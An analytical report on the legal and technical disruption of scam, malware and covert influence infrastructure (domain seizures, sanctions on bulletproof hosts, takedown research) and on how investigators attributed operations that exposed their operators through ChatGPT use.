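The company must also identify a law that the defendants broke in a way that harmed it. The law blog internetcases (2026) describes Microsoft's case against people who allegedly sold fraudulent certificates that made malware look like legitimate software. Microsoft relied on laws against racketeering, computer intrusion and misleading use of trademarks, and added claims such as breach of contract.

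A judge who hears only one side can approve an order that is too broad. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order transferring 23 domains to itself so that it could fight two networks of hacked computers. The domains belonged to No-IP, a service that millions of people used for unrelated purposes. According to the digital rights group EFF, Microsoft began returning the domains two days later and admitted in a settlement that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved with the networks.

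Sanctions against a hosting company work by cutting it off from the businesses it depends on. Once a government lists the company, banks in that country must freeze its money and other firms there must stop dealing with it. A host needs space in a data center and a larger network to carry its traffic. It also needs IP addresses, which in Europe come from RIPE NCC, a nonprofit registry in Amsterdam. RIPE NCC freezes the registrations of companies on the EU's list so that they can't transfer their addresses, but it doesn't take the addresses away. A host that hears about the listing early can transfer its addresses before the freeze.

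### Why fraud is easier to act on

ICANN's amended contracts with registrars and registries took effect on April 5, 2024. A registrar with actionable evidence of "DNS abuse" must now promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. The contracts define DNS abuse as malware, networks of hacked computers, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. In the first six months, ICANN's staff opened 192 investigations, which led to more than 2,700 domains being suspended. The rules don't cover domains with country endings such as .fr or .me.

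Norvale is a borderline case of phishing, which means tricking people into revealing sensitive information, usually by imitating someone they trust. A site that copies a real broker and asks for passwords clearly qualifies, but Norvale is an invented firm that asks for deposits. Norvale's registrar could still suspend the domain under its terms of service, which normally forbid fraud, but ICANN might not be able to force the registrar to.

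The *Courier* clearly falls outside the list, which doesn't include deceptive political content. ICANN's bylaws also bar it from regulating what websites publish. Governments have trouble acting too, because false newspaper stories are often legal and American law protects much false political speech. Norvale's fraud, by contrast, is a crime everywhere. Its victims can testify to their losses or join a lawsuit, while readers misled by the *Courier* have lost nothing that a court can easily measure.

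The construction firm's rival could sue the people behind the *Courier* for libel if it could identify them. Prosecutors who want to seize an influence operation's domains have to look for some other offense that its operators committed while running it.

### Doppelganger

Doppelganger's operators published pro-Russian articles on copies of newspapers' websites, including washingtonpost.pm. Fake social media accounts and paid advertisements distributed full links to the articles. The domain alone led to a blank or error page, so a registrar's employee who checked a complaint by visiting the home page would not have seen the copied site.

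The FBI's affidavit combines registrar records with internal papers from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor. The records show that four invented customers bought domains from three American registrars. They paid partly in cryptocurrency, which the FBI traced to an exchange account belonging to a man in Russia. He told American investigators in March 2024 that he changed money for strangers and didn't know who they were, so the payment trail ended at a middleman. One of the invented customers had also connected through at least three layers of rented servers.

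The FBI also noted that most logins roughly matched Moscow business hours. Times of day are weak evidence here, because one customer bought seized domains at times ranging from 4:22 a.m. to 6:08 p.m. in Moscow, which would suit office workers across much of Europe and Asia.

The contractor's papers are far better evidence. They include at least 27 invoices for translations, with file names that correspond to headlines on the fake sites. One invoice from December 2023 lists a piece about a crumbling coalition of American allies in the Middle East, and an article with nearly the same headline appeared on washingtonpost.pm. The agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, also took notes at at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration. The notes record a senior official whom the FBI identifies as Sergei Kiriyenko commenting on proposals and giving instructions.

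The papers are less reliable about the campaign's effects, because the agency wanted to impress its client. In September 2024 a group of European news outlets reported on a separate leak from the agency, in which it counted 33.9 million comments for the first four months of that year. The campaign's operators also used its exposure as evidence of success in their reports. One document in the FBI's collection lists 15 publications about Doppelganger, from Meta, the *Washington Post* and others, and cites the West's concern as proof that the project was effective.

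Doppelganger used AI for some of this work. Records from Meta indicate that the operators used AI tools to make images and videos for advertisements attacking American politicians. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to the campaign that had used its models to write comments and translate articles. Using AI was not an offense and did not affect whether the seizure was lawful.

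Prosecutors relied mainly on sanctions law. The United States had sanctioned Kiriyenko in March 2021 and the agency in March 2024, and American companies may not serve anyone under these sanctions without a license. The operators bought American domains for Kiriyenko and the agency, which caused the sellers to break sanctions law. Sending money from abroad to promote that violation is money laundering, and the government can take property involved in it. Prosecutors also relied on counterfeiting law for domains that displayed registered American trademarks.

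The legal argument depended on Kiriyenko because the operators had bought some of the domains by 2022, more than a year before the agency went on the sanctions list. Those original purchases broke sanctions law only if the operators were working for someone already on the list, as Kiriyenko was. The notes from his meetings were therefore part of the legal case as well as the attribution.

On September 4, 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains. The Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and two entities at the same time, according to the department's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*.

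The count of 32 domains probably overstates the operators' loss. The FBI noted that *Süddeutsche Zeitung* appeared to have already taken over one imitation of its site. Imitations of *Le Monde* and *Le Parisien* had moved to Nameshield, a French registrar that specializes in brand protection. The FBI attributes those transfers to the operators, but the newspapers may have recovered the domains themselves.

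U.S. authorities could not seize some domains. The FBI believed that delfi.top, which imitated a Baltic news site, was still active and controlled by the agency behind the operation, but it was not among the 32 domains seized. Its owner had moved it to a Canadian registrar that February, and the .top registry is Chinese.

The operators had also lost domains before the seizure. They had bought 33 from GoDaddy under one of the four invented customer identities, and only nine were active by the time of the affidavit. The rest had lapsed or been suspended while the campaign continued. The campaign also continued after the seizure. Before Germany's election in February 2025, the German research organization CeMAS found hundreds of posts on X that fitted the campaign's usual pattern.

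### RedVDS

RedVDS rented out virtual Windows computers for as little as $24 a month. Its customers used them to send phishing emails, break into mailboxes and alter the payment details on invoices. Microsoft (2026) linked the service to about $40 million in reported losses in the United States since March 2025.

The operators had set up one Windows computer and copied it for every customer without changing its name. Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026) reports that every machine the company identified was called WIN-BUNS25TD77J. Legitimate cloud companies generate a different name for each machine, so the shared name is very strong evidence that the machines came from the same supplier. It is no evidence that the same customer used them, and Microsoft found several separate criminal groups using the service.

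Some customers wrote English emails with ChatGPT or other OpenAI tools, and Microsoft saw attackers use face-swapping, video manipulation or voice cloning in hundreds of cases. Microsoft's list of "AI tools" visited from these machines is less informative, because it includes Grammarly and websites that find sales contacts.

In January 2026 Microsoft announced lawsuits in the United States and Britain. Two victims joined the case: a drug company that had lost more than $7.3 million and a Florida condominium association that had lost nearly $500,000. *Fraud as a service* (Walsh, Mercer and Bugg, 2026) describes the British suit as Microsoft's first civil cybercrime claim in the UK. Microsoft seized the two domains that hosted the marketplace and the customer portal. German authorities and Europol took part in the wider operation.

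Losing the portal would not necessarily disconnect the computers RedVDS had already rented out, because customers log in to them directly. It would stop new orders and leave customers no easy way to renew a machine or replace one that failed. RedVDS owned no data centers and leased its machines from at least five hosting companies in five countries. Those companies would have to remove the machines still running, and the machines' identical name would help the companies find them.

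Michael Bell, the head of a security company, told SC Media that criminals had moved to RedVDS after Microsoft took down RaccoonO365 the previous fall, and would now move again. His forecast is plausible, but the earlier move is doubtful. RaccoonO365 sold phishing kits and RedVDS sold computers to run them on, so a criminal could have used both at once. Microsoft's account refers to RedVDS users who had used RaccoonO365 before its takedown, but does not show that they switched.

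Microsoft's figures for RedVDS end at the takedown, so they can't be used to measure how much crime the takedown prevented. Reported losses would be a poor measure anyway, because the presence or absence of one large theft could hide the effect of closing the service. The drug company alone accounts for about 18% of the $40 million. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the company's later action against other suppliers, including Tycoon 2FA, one of the largest phishing services, and the certificate sellers.

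### Funnull

Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, was much closer to Norvale's line of business. On May 29, 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, a Chinese national. In *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* (2025), the department linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims of those sites had reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

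Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to scammers. It also supplied website designs and used software to generate large numbers of domain names. When a cloud company blocked an address, the scammers could quickly switch to another.

The arrangement left a trace in public DNS records. A domain can point to another name instead of directly to a server address, and many scam sites pointed to names that Funnull controlled. Funnull could then move hundreds of sites by changing a single record. On the day of the sanctions, the FBI published 548 of these names, which it had linked to more than 332,000 domains since January. An investigator could look up which Funnull name a scam site pointed to, then find hundreds of other sites that pointed to the same name. As with RedVDS, this showed only that the sites shared a supplier.

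To support its case against Liu, the Treasury cited spreadsheets and other documents about employees' work, which included assigning domains to criminals. It did not publish these documents. The Treasury acted under an executive order that lets the government freeze the property of people involved in serious cybercrime abroad, so the government did not have to win a trial or go to court over each of the 332,000 domains.

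American companies were slow to apply the ban. In July 2025, Krebs reported in *Big Tech's Mixed Response to U.S. Treasury Sanctions* that Liu still had accounts with Facebook, GitHub, PayPal and X. Those accounts show that the companies had not fully complied, but old social media profiles matter less than whether cloud companies kept selling addresses to Funnull's resellers. Cloud companies can have trouble recognizing a banned customer who buys through somebody else.

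Overall, reported American losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose from about $5.8 billion in 2024 to over $7.2 billion in 2025. The sanctions might still have helped, since losses could have been higher without them, and victims often report a loss months after paying.

### Stark Industries and Aeza

Stark Industries appeared in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It sold hosting on behalf of a company run by two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti. The EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers on May 20, 2025, for enabling Russian cyberattacks and information manipulation. According to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026), Stark had reportedly hosted websites tied to Reliable Recent News, one of Doppelganger's brands.

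The brothers had warning of the sanctions because Moldovan media reported the leaked plans about twelve days early, according to GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game*. By the time the EU acted, Stark's network had a new registered owner and its Russian equipment had moved to a Moscow company. Recorded Future (2025) found that nine days after the sanctions, the parent company renamed itself THE.Hosting and transferred assets to WorkTitans, a Dutch firm. RIPE NCC's public records showed the transfers, so outsiders could trace the company to its new name.

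On May 18, 2026, a year after the sanctions, Dutch financial investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested Andrey Nesterenko and Youssef Zinad, whom they suspect of making resources available to a company under sanctions. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had reported the previous September that the two men controlled WorkTitans, and that it connected to the wider internet only through Nesterenko's company, MIRhosting. After the raid, THE.Hosting told customers that it could not recover the data on their servers.

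Nesterenko denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the EU acted. But helping the brothers after May 20 could be illegal even if the sale came earlier, so the court will need to know who controlled WorkTitans and where its profits went.

A separate dispute concerns attacks on Danish government bodies in November 2025. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* saw data suggesting that the attackers had used WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any other networks. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) reports MIRhosting's reply that all 4,468 traffic anomalies it detected around that time were incoming attacks. If MIRhosting's data are complete, large attacks are unlikely to have come from its network, but a server there could still have sent commands to other computers, since that takes very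 little traffic.

Aeza, a Russian host, had less warning and moved just as fast. It is the company whose infrastructure DFRLab linked to the site listing Moldovan "traitors." The United States announced sanctions on July 1, 2025, in coordination with Britain, because Aeza had hosted ransomware and software for stealing passwords. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) traces what the company did with its addresses:

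| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By July 2, 2025 | Aeza starts moving addresses to a Serbian company registered with RIPE NCC on the day of the sanctions |
| July 4 | More addresses go to Hypercore, a British company |
| November 19 | The United States and its allies put both companies under sanctions |
| December | Recorded Future sees more malicious activity on Aeza's networks |
| February 2026 | Hypercore's addresses start moving to an Estonian company |

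Each move left a public record, and governments took more than four months to respond to the first two. Aurologic, a German company that carries other networks' traffic, also remained an important supplier to Aeza after the American sanctions, which did not directly bind German firms.

On the network of Media Land, another Russian host that the allies listed on November 19, Recorded Future instead saw malicious activity fall sharply in December, after a high in November. Two companies and one month are too little data to explain the difference. Recorded Future counts malware servers that it can recognize, so neither figure measures how many scam or propaganda sites the companies hosted.

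Seizing servers has had clearer effects. In November 2025 Dutch police raided a bulletproof host that Recorded Future identifies as CrazyRDP, and malicious activity stopped on all of its networks. CrazyRDP's customers lost the servers they were using, though they may have bought others elsewhere.

In October 2026, the FBI seized only the domain of another bulletproof host, Virtualine, which took away the website the company used to attract customers. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, lists five other names under which Virtualine traded. Seizing the domain doesn't stop the company from selling under one of those names, just as seizing one CopyCop domain wouldn't remove a copy of the site from another.

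### What researchers have measured

The best measurements come from websites that sell DDoS attacks, which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic. Customers pay a small fee and enter the target's address. Researchers can count the attacks with sensors across the internet, without relying on victims to report them.

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of domain seizures by the United States and its partners. They combined millions of attack records from academic and industry sources with data on web traffic, visits to seized domains, sellers' own statistics, and chats among sellers and customers.

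| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 48 | 13 |
| Services that returned | Over half, typically after one day | All, typically after two days |
| Attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40% | Little change |

Most sellers who came back had trouble finding their customers again. Their new domains closely resembled the old ones but drew 80–90% less traffic. Some sellers left the business, and customers seemed to feel less safe, judging by the chats.

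The fall in attacks lasted six weeks at most. Even if attacks had stayed 40% lower throughout, the operation would have prevented about 2.4 weeks' worth of attacks, or less than 5% of a year's total. It may have prevented more if some customers quit for good, but such a small lasting effect would be hard to detect in a market whose size changes from month to month. The researchers also had no market unaffected by the operation to compare against, because the operation was international.

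An earlier operation seems to have worked for longer. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) found in *Booting the Booters* that an FBI operation in December 2018 reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. In December 2022 police seized domains and also arrested seven alleged administrators, so that operation was not obviously milder. Sellers may have learned by then to keep spare domains.

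Years can pass before authorities act against the same service again. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that the Justice Department seized a domain connected to NightmareStresser in 2022 and took down its site in September 2026. Between the two actions, the service called itself the longest-running of its kind.

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) examines the supply side of bulletproof hosting, using databases that Dutch police seized when they shut down the provider MaxiDed. The databases covered its customers, suppliers and accounts. MaxiDed was a marketplace where merchants resold servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so putting pressure on any one of those companies would have made little difference.

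MaxiDed's profit margins were very slim. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable, and that the other promising option was to take down the marketplace. MaxiDed is only one company, and hosts that police catch may be less careful or less profitable than the ones they miss.

These findings probably apply best to RedVDS, which also leased its machines from ordinary hosts, resold them cheaply, and depended on customers finding and trusting its name. A successor would face the same problem as the DDoS sellers who came back under new domains.

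They apply less well to Norvale, whose victims arrive through advertisements and have never heard of the firm, so a new domain with a new name works as well as the old one. The same is true of Doppelganger's copies, which readers reached through links in posts. Its operators could put a new domain in the next post without losing regular visitors.

### Higher costs or a change of address

People who favor repeated disruption don't expect any one action to end the trade. Bell argues that operators have to rebuild, regain customers' trust and set up new payment channels, and that this friction is useful even if the operators survive. The slim margins at MaxiDed, the lost traffic of the DDoS sellers and the earlier campaign against the merchant accounts of pirated-software sellers support this.

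Sanctions also have a delayed benefit, which an assessment of their first month would miss. They barely interrupted Stark, but they made it a crime to help the company, which gave Dutch investigators their grounds for the raid a year later. American prosecutors likewise based the Doppelganger seizures on sanctions from 2021 and 2024.

The argument against these measures is that the activity simply moves. Stark's customers had working servers for most of the year after the sanctions, all the DDoS services seized in the second wave returned, and Doppelganger kept posting. Moving can also make operators harder to follow. If they leave an American registrar for one that ignores court orders, investigators can no longer seize the next domain or obtain the customer records, which may be more useful than the domain.

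Higher costs deter operators only if they are large relative to income. Doubling the price of a $24 computer would not deter someone who steals $7.3 million, but it might make a spammer who earns a few dollars a day from the same computer give up. A state funded Doppelganger's operators, and a contractor with such a client may be able to cite a takedown when asking for a larger budget.

Counting activity only at the targeted host can't settle whether a takedown reduces fraud or moves it elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 scam sites are online and one host has 400 of them. A raid removes all 400, but 300 move to other hosts, whose total rises from 600 to 900. A press release could accurately report a 100% drop at the raided host, although the total number of scam sites fell by only 10%.

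To find out which is right, researchers would need weekly counts across all hosts, from well before the raid to at least six months after it. They would also need a comparison group that the raid didn't affect, such as scams that use a different kind of hosting. For fraud, the dates victims paid are more useful than the dates they complained. For influence operations, the number of people who see the posts matters more than the number of domains.

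Researchers could also check hosting prices, many of which are listed on the hosts' own websites. If a raid raises costs, the surviving hosts should be able to charge more. Steady prices would suggest that plenty of spare servers were available.

The best evidence is probably in the customer records police have already seized. Investigators could match email addresses and wallets in one host's database with those in the next host's to see which customers moved, how long they took and how many never reappeared. MaxiDed's databases allowed a close study of a single company, and the 800 servers from the Dutch raid may hold records of where Stark's customers had come from.

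## How operators separate the parts, and what still connects them

A hosting company's customer records lead to whoever rented the server. If the *Courier*'s marketing agency had paid a freelancer to rent it, the police would find someone who knows the agency only by a username and has never heard of the construction firm. Investigators use the term compartmentalization for keeping the parts of an operation separate so that exposing one does not reveal the others.

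Operators don't always separate the parts of an operation for secrecy. Separation that looks carefully planned may be ordinary outsourcing. An agency that can't write Spanish hires someone who can, and buying a Facebook page with followers is quicker than building an audience.

### Hired contractors

Trolling Stone, the campaign in defense of the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, divided its work among people in several countries. OpenAI thought some of the activity likely came from Argentina and Kazakhstan, in addition to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. The users wrote short news items for the campaign's Facebook pages, translated articles about the case from Russian, and wrote comments to post under those articles. The user in Pakistan, whose activity OpenAI connected to a for-hire actor, wrote prompts in English, while the others mostly used Russian.

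Facebook's public page details linked some of these countries. *El Horizonte*, which claimed an editorial address in Argentina, and two other pages each had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A fourth page had managers in Pakistan and Uruguay. Very few local news pages probably have that combination, so it is good evidence that the pages were connected, but it doesn't show who hired the managers.

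Instructions can also connect contractors to a client. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out somebody else's instructions, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate a different set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. OpenAI could see both sides of this working relationship only because both users relied on ChatGPT.

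The users of some Russian-language accounts also wrote promotional material for women's groups, with references to yoga and shamanism. Press reports have described such activities as recruiting tactics of Rudnev's alleged cult. The material suggests that these users were closer to the movement than a contractor hired for one job would be. But OpenAI could not confirm what the groups did, and a publicity firm could also have written this material as one of several jobs for the same client.

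OpenAI concluded that the users behind the campaign against American data centers were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. In their work reports, they discussed keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. If one account is exposed, this separation helps protect the others, and hiring a contractor helps protect the client in the same way. But the team had ChatGPT polish the reports, so OpenAI's records contained the team's plan for avoiding detection. The team also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. A program that logs in to all the accounts has to store their details together, so anyone who obtained the team's computer could probably find them all.

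A contractor's name sometimes appears in public. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes likely Chinese users who generated Spanish-language articles that Latin American news sites published. Some of the sites linked the named author to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. An investigator can look up a company's owners and other clients, but the company may be only a supplier. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) judged that operation consistent with the work of a marketing company, but that judgment doesn't establish who the customer was.

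### Bought accounts and borrowed outlets

No Bell would have looked to readers like several unrelated African news pages and a Norwegian-trained academic. Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI found a single ChatGPT account, likely in Russia, whose user wrote material for both the pages and the academic. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in edits and feedback in Russian, attributing them to a manager.

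The page "Kenya Watchtower" had an earlier name, which is why OpenAI thinks the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier. A bought page keeps its seller's history, so its creation date and first posts may reveal nothing about the buyer. The old name can still help investigators look for the seller, who may have sold pages to other operations. But a name change doesn't prove a sale, since the operators could have started the page themselves for another purpose.

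Facebook listed some No Bell pages as having managers in Russia and Ukraine. The Russian location supports OpenAI's conclusion about the ChatGPT account. The Ukrainian location is harder to interpret, because it could mean a hired helper, a previous owner, a VPN or somebody in Russian-occupied territory.

The academic was "Dr Manuel Godsin," who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no trace of him in Norway's research database or the university's library. A photo that accompanied some of the articles also appeared on the profile of a law student in St. Petersburg. As with the Turkish outlets that carried Storm-1516's stories, registration and server records lead only to the real news sites that published the articles. The byline connects articles on different sites much as a shared tracking code does, and operators have a similar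 reason to reuse it, since an editor is more likely to accept an author who already has publications.

An Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used seven such authors. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles on about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors. OpenAI said a commercial contractor appeared to be running the operation, but it could not identify the contractor.

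Unlike outsiders, the editors had the pitch emails and could compare the four authors' addresses, sending times and phrasing. If an outlet paid its contributors, it would also have bank or payment account details. Middle East Monitor has taken down the author pages, which stops new readers from finding the articles there but also makes it harder for outsiders to study them.

Borrowing an outlet also brings more readers. The Iranian operators' social media comments attracted little attention, while one outlet that published their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years. Those that reached real media outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts. Operators therefore have a reason to borrow outlets, which leaves fewer domains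 and servers to trace, even if they aren't worried about investigators.

### Front organizations and unwitting staff

The International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank, did have its own website. OpenAI says the domain was registered in February 2025. Fortune (2026) checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025. OpenAI's sample includes articles dated as early as September, so either the archive missed some or the site backdated them. A domain that stays empty for months could belong to a front prepared in advance or to an honest institute that was slow to start.

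The articles were much stronger evidence of deception. OpenAI checked 36 that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as an expert on migration. Fortune found that it also listed scholars who had died before the institute existed, and the Council on Foreign Relations says its experts never agreed to appear. Anyone could have discovered most of this by searching the web and sending emails, without domain or hosting records.

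None of it pointed to Russia, however. The public clue was an article that mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition." German speakers called that government the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colors, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. The text was probably machine-translated and not checked. This narrows down the writer's language but doesn't establish the writer's country or employer.

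OpenAI connected the institute to Russia through ChatGPT users who wrote prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. One also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at several countries and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. A few of the channels sometimes shared the institute's posts, but that alone would have been weak evidence, since unconnected channels often share links.

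The evidence that these users controlled the institute is weaker than the evidence that they promoted it. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the users in Russia. They could have been willing partners, or recruits who didn't know about the Russian connection. Or they may have founded the institute themselves and paid a Russian supplier for publicity, although the institute's pro-Russian "sovereignty index" and the machine-translated articles make this less likely.

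The evidence of control is better for Dark Clark, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers alongside the Iranian campaign. The operators' front, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its supposed head, "Mia Clark," was invented. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators used this name to hire, pay and direct researchers. OpenAI found more than 60 articles by the center.

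Hiring honest researchers who don't know their real employer protects the operators in two ways. The articles contain no copied text or translation errors, and a researcher under questioning can name only Mia Clark. But the researchers have her emails and a record of who paid them, and they have little reason to protect her once they learn the truth. The method is older than chatbots, and OpenAI compared it to a 2020 operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet.

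Dark Clark's operators exposed themselves by using ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior. The reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions, so OpenAI concluded that the users were likely running the center rather than working for it or watching it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had investigated *DC Weekly*, told NPR that the operators were trying to use AI to do less work, but that in this case it helped get them caught.

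The reports also connected activities that shared no website or name. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. In Bolivia, Johnson reports, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that the government would shut off La Paz's water. The government denied it.

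Dark Clark's operators also took credit for some events they had nothing to do with, and they could have read about the Peruvian events in a newspaper. The fake documents and audio scripts that Antoniuk says they created with ChatGPT are better evidence, if they predate the versions that circulated online.

### Who was above Dark Clark

OpenAI saw possible connections between Dark Clark and Politology, but did not attribute Dark Clark to a Russian agency. Politology, also known as La Compania, continues influence work that Yevgeny Prigozhin ran alongside the Wagner mercenary group until his reported death in 2023. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organization. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his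 dogs.

Neither clue is strong. People who worked for Politology would know what it was, although they might ask for press coverage of it to include in a report. A rival contractor might be equally curious. The claims of credit are weak evidence because these operators habitually make false ones.

More is known about who controls Politology, because its internal documents were leaked. The Rio Times reports that The Continent, a pan-African outlet, received the documents and shared them with the journalism network Forbidden Stories, and that European security sources and Russia specialists authenticated them. They describe more than 60 agents in over 30 countries. According to Lautman, they showed that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken over the network. The investigation also named two Russian companies that the SVR allegedly used to conceal its funding. If Dark Clark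 belonged to Politology, the leak would identify its sponsor, but only the two weak clues connect Dark Clark to Politology.

A payment record might settle the question. In July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner reported finding invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic. The group did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. OpenAI could compare the ChatGPT invoices with the billing records of the accounts it banned, and a match could link an account to him without anyone reading its prompts.

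### What the ordinary records would have shown

| Operation | Domain and hosting records | Payment records | What connected its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Very little, since its pages were on Facebook | Perhaps the client of the Pakistani contractor | ChatGPT accounts and Facebook page details |
| No Bell | The African publishers' own details | Perhaps the purchase of a page | Meta's lead, a ChatGPT account and a byline |
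| Burke Institute | A new domain and a site that stayed empty for months | Perhaps whoever paid the registrar | ChatGPT accounts |
| Dark Clark | Perhaps the buyer of the center's domain | The source of the researchers' wages | Reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT |
| Bogus Bylines | The publishers' own details | Perhaps the contractor's client | ChatGPT accounts and bylines |
| Data center campaign | Very little, since it posted on social media | Perhaps the provincial governments' contracts | Work reports in ChatGPT accounts |

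Domain and hosting records alone would probably not have exposed any of these operations. They might have made an investigator suspicious of the Burke Institute, but thousands of honest organizations also have new domains and thin websites. Pivoting would not have helped much either, because it works best when an operator builds many similar sites.

Payment records could have shown more, and for Dark Clark they might have been enough. A researcher's bank could see which account paid the wages, and that account presumably paid the other researchers too. But someone would first have had to suspect a small institute that published on Indian migration. If the wages came through a money transfer company or another front, the bank would also have needed help from abroad.

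These cases make AI companies' records look more important than they generally are, because OpenAI chose and investigated all six and could hardly have found an operation that never used ChatGPT. Recorded Future and DFRLab found CopyCop's sites through registration and server records, so a table of their cases would make those records look more important.

### Four separations and 300 sites

Investigators identify groups of sites more often than sponsors, partly because they have to get past several separations to reach a sponsor. Suppose the trail from one of the *Courier*'s websites runs to the freelancer who built it, then to the agency, then to a consultant who pays the agency, and finally to the construction firm. If an investigator has a 50% chance of getting past each of these four separations, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of reaching the firm is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ×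 0.5, or about 6%.

Now suppose the agency runs 300 sites, and each has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that reveals its connection to the others. Each site then has a 99% chance of containing no such mistake, so the chance that all 300 contain none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of at least one revealing mistake is therefore about 95%.

Each site an operator adds gives investigators another chance to find a connection to the rest, so the agency could be careful with 99 sites out of 100 and still have its network exposed through the last one. Separations between the sites and their sponsor protect the sponsor, because investigators can lose the trail at any one of them. The construction firm could therefore stay hidden even if each separation had only a 50% chance of holding.

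Both calculations assume independence. The first assumes that getting past one separation doesn't change the odds of getting past the next, and the second assumes that a mistake on one site doesn't make mistakes on others more likely. Real operations often violate both assumptions.

Leaks are the main exception to the first, because a single set of internal files can reveal the freelancer, the agency, the consultant and the client at once, as Politology's did for much of its organization. If there is a 5% chance of such a leak, and the investigator otherwise has the same 6% chance as before, the total chance of finding the sponsor rises to about 11%. Adding a fifth separation would cut the chance of finding the sponsor without a leak to about 3%, but it would not change the chance of a leak.

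Mistakes on websites also tend to come in groups, because operators copy a site that works. Suppose the agency builds its 300 sites in ten batches of 30, and each batch has a 1% chance of a mistake that appears on every site in it. The average number of flawed sites is still three, but the chance of any mistake falls from 95% to about 10%, and each mistake exposes 30 sites at once. An operator who copies one careful setup may therefore stay hidden longer but lose more sites when a mistake does occur.

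Another assumption in the model is that investigators start at the website. In the Dark Clark case, OpenAI started much closer to the sponsor, with reports written for a superior. It did not have to trace the center's researchers back to Mia Clark and then to Russia, but it still could not identify the superior.

### Shared suppliers

Operators can hide real connections by separating the parts of an operation, but investigators can also infer a false connection when two clients share a supplier. Suppose the *Courier*'s agency also sells slimming pills for another client and puts both clients' sites on one server. An investigator who finds the server could conclude that the construction firm sells the pills. She would have identified the agency correctly but attributed one client's activities to the other.

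The same can happen with suppliers of fake accounts, articles or images, and with the shared servers discussed earlier. In June 2026, OpenAI found that an X account from the campaign against American tariffs and technology policy had posted the same images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., as accounts from an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI was right to call this "insufficient" to connect the two operations conclusively, since both could have taken the images from the same place.

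OpenAI judged that a group of X accounts falsely claiming a leak of ChatGPT users' data was likely part of the same network as the tariff campaign's accounts. The group reposted material from the tariff campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted that post, and all of them appeared to be fake. They were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

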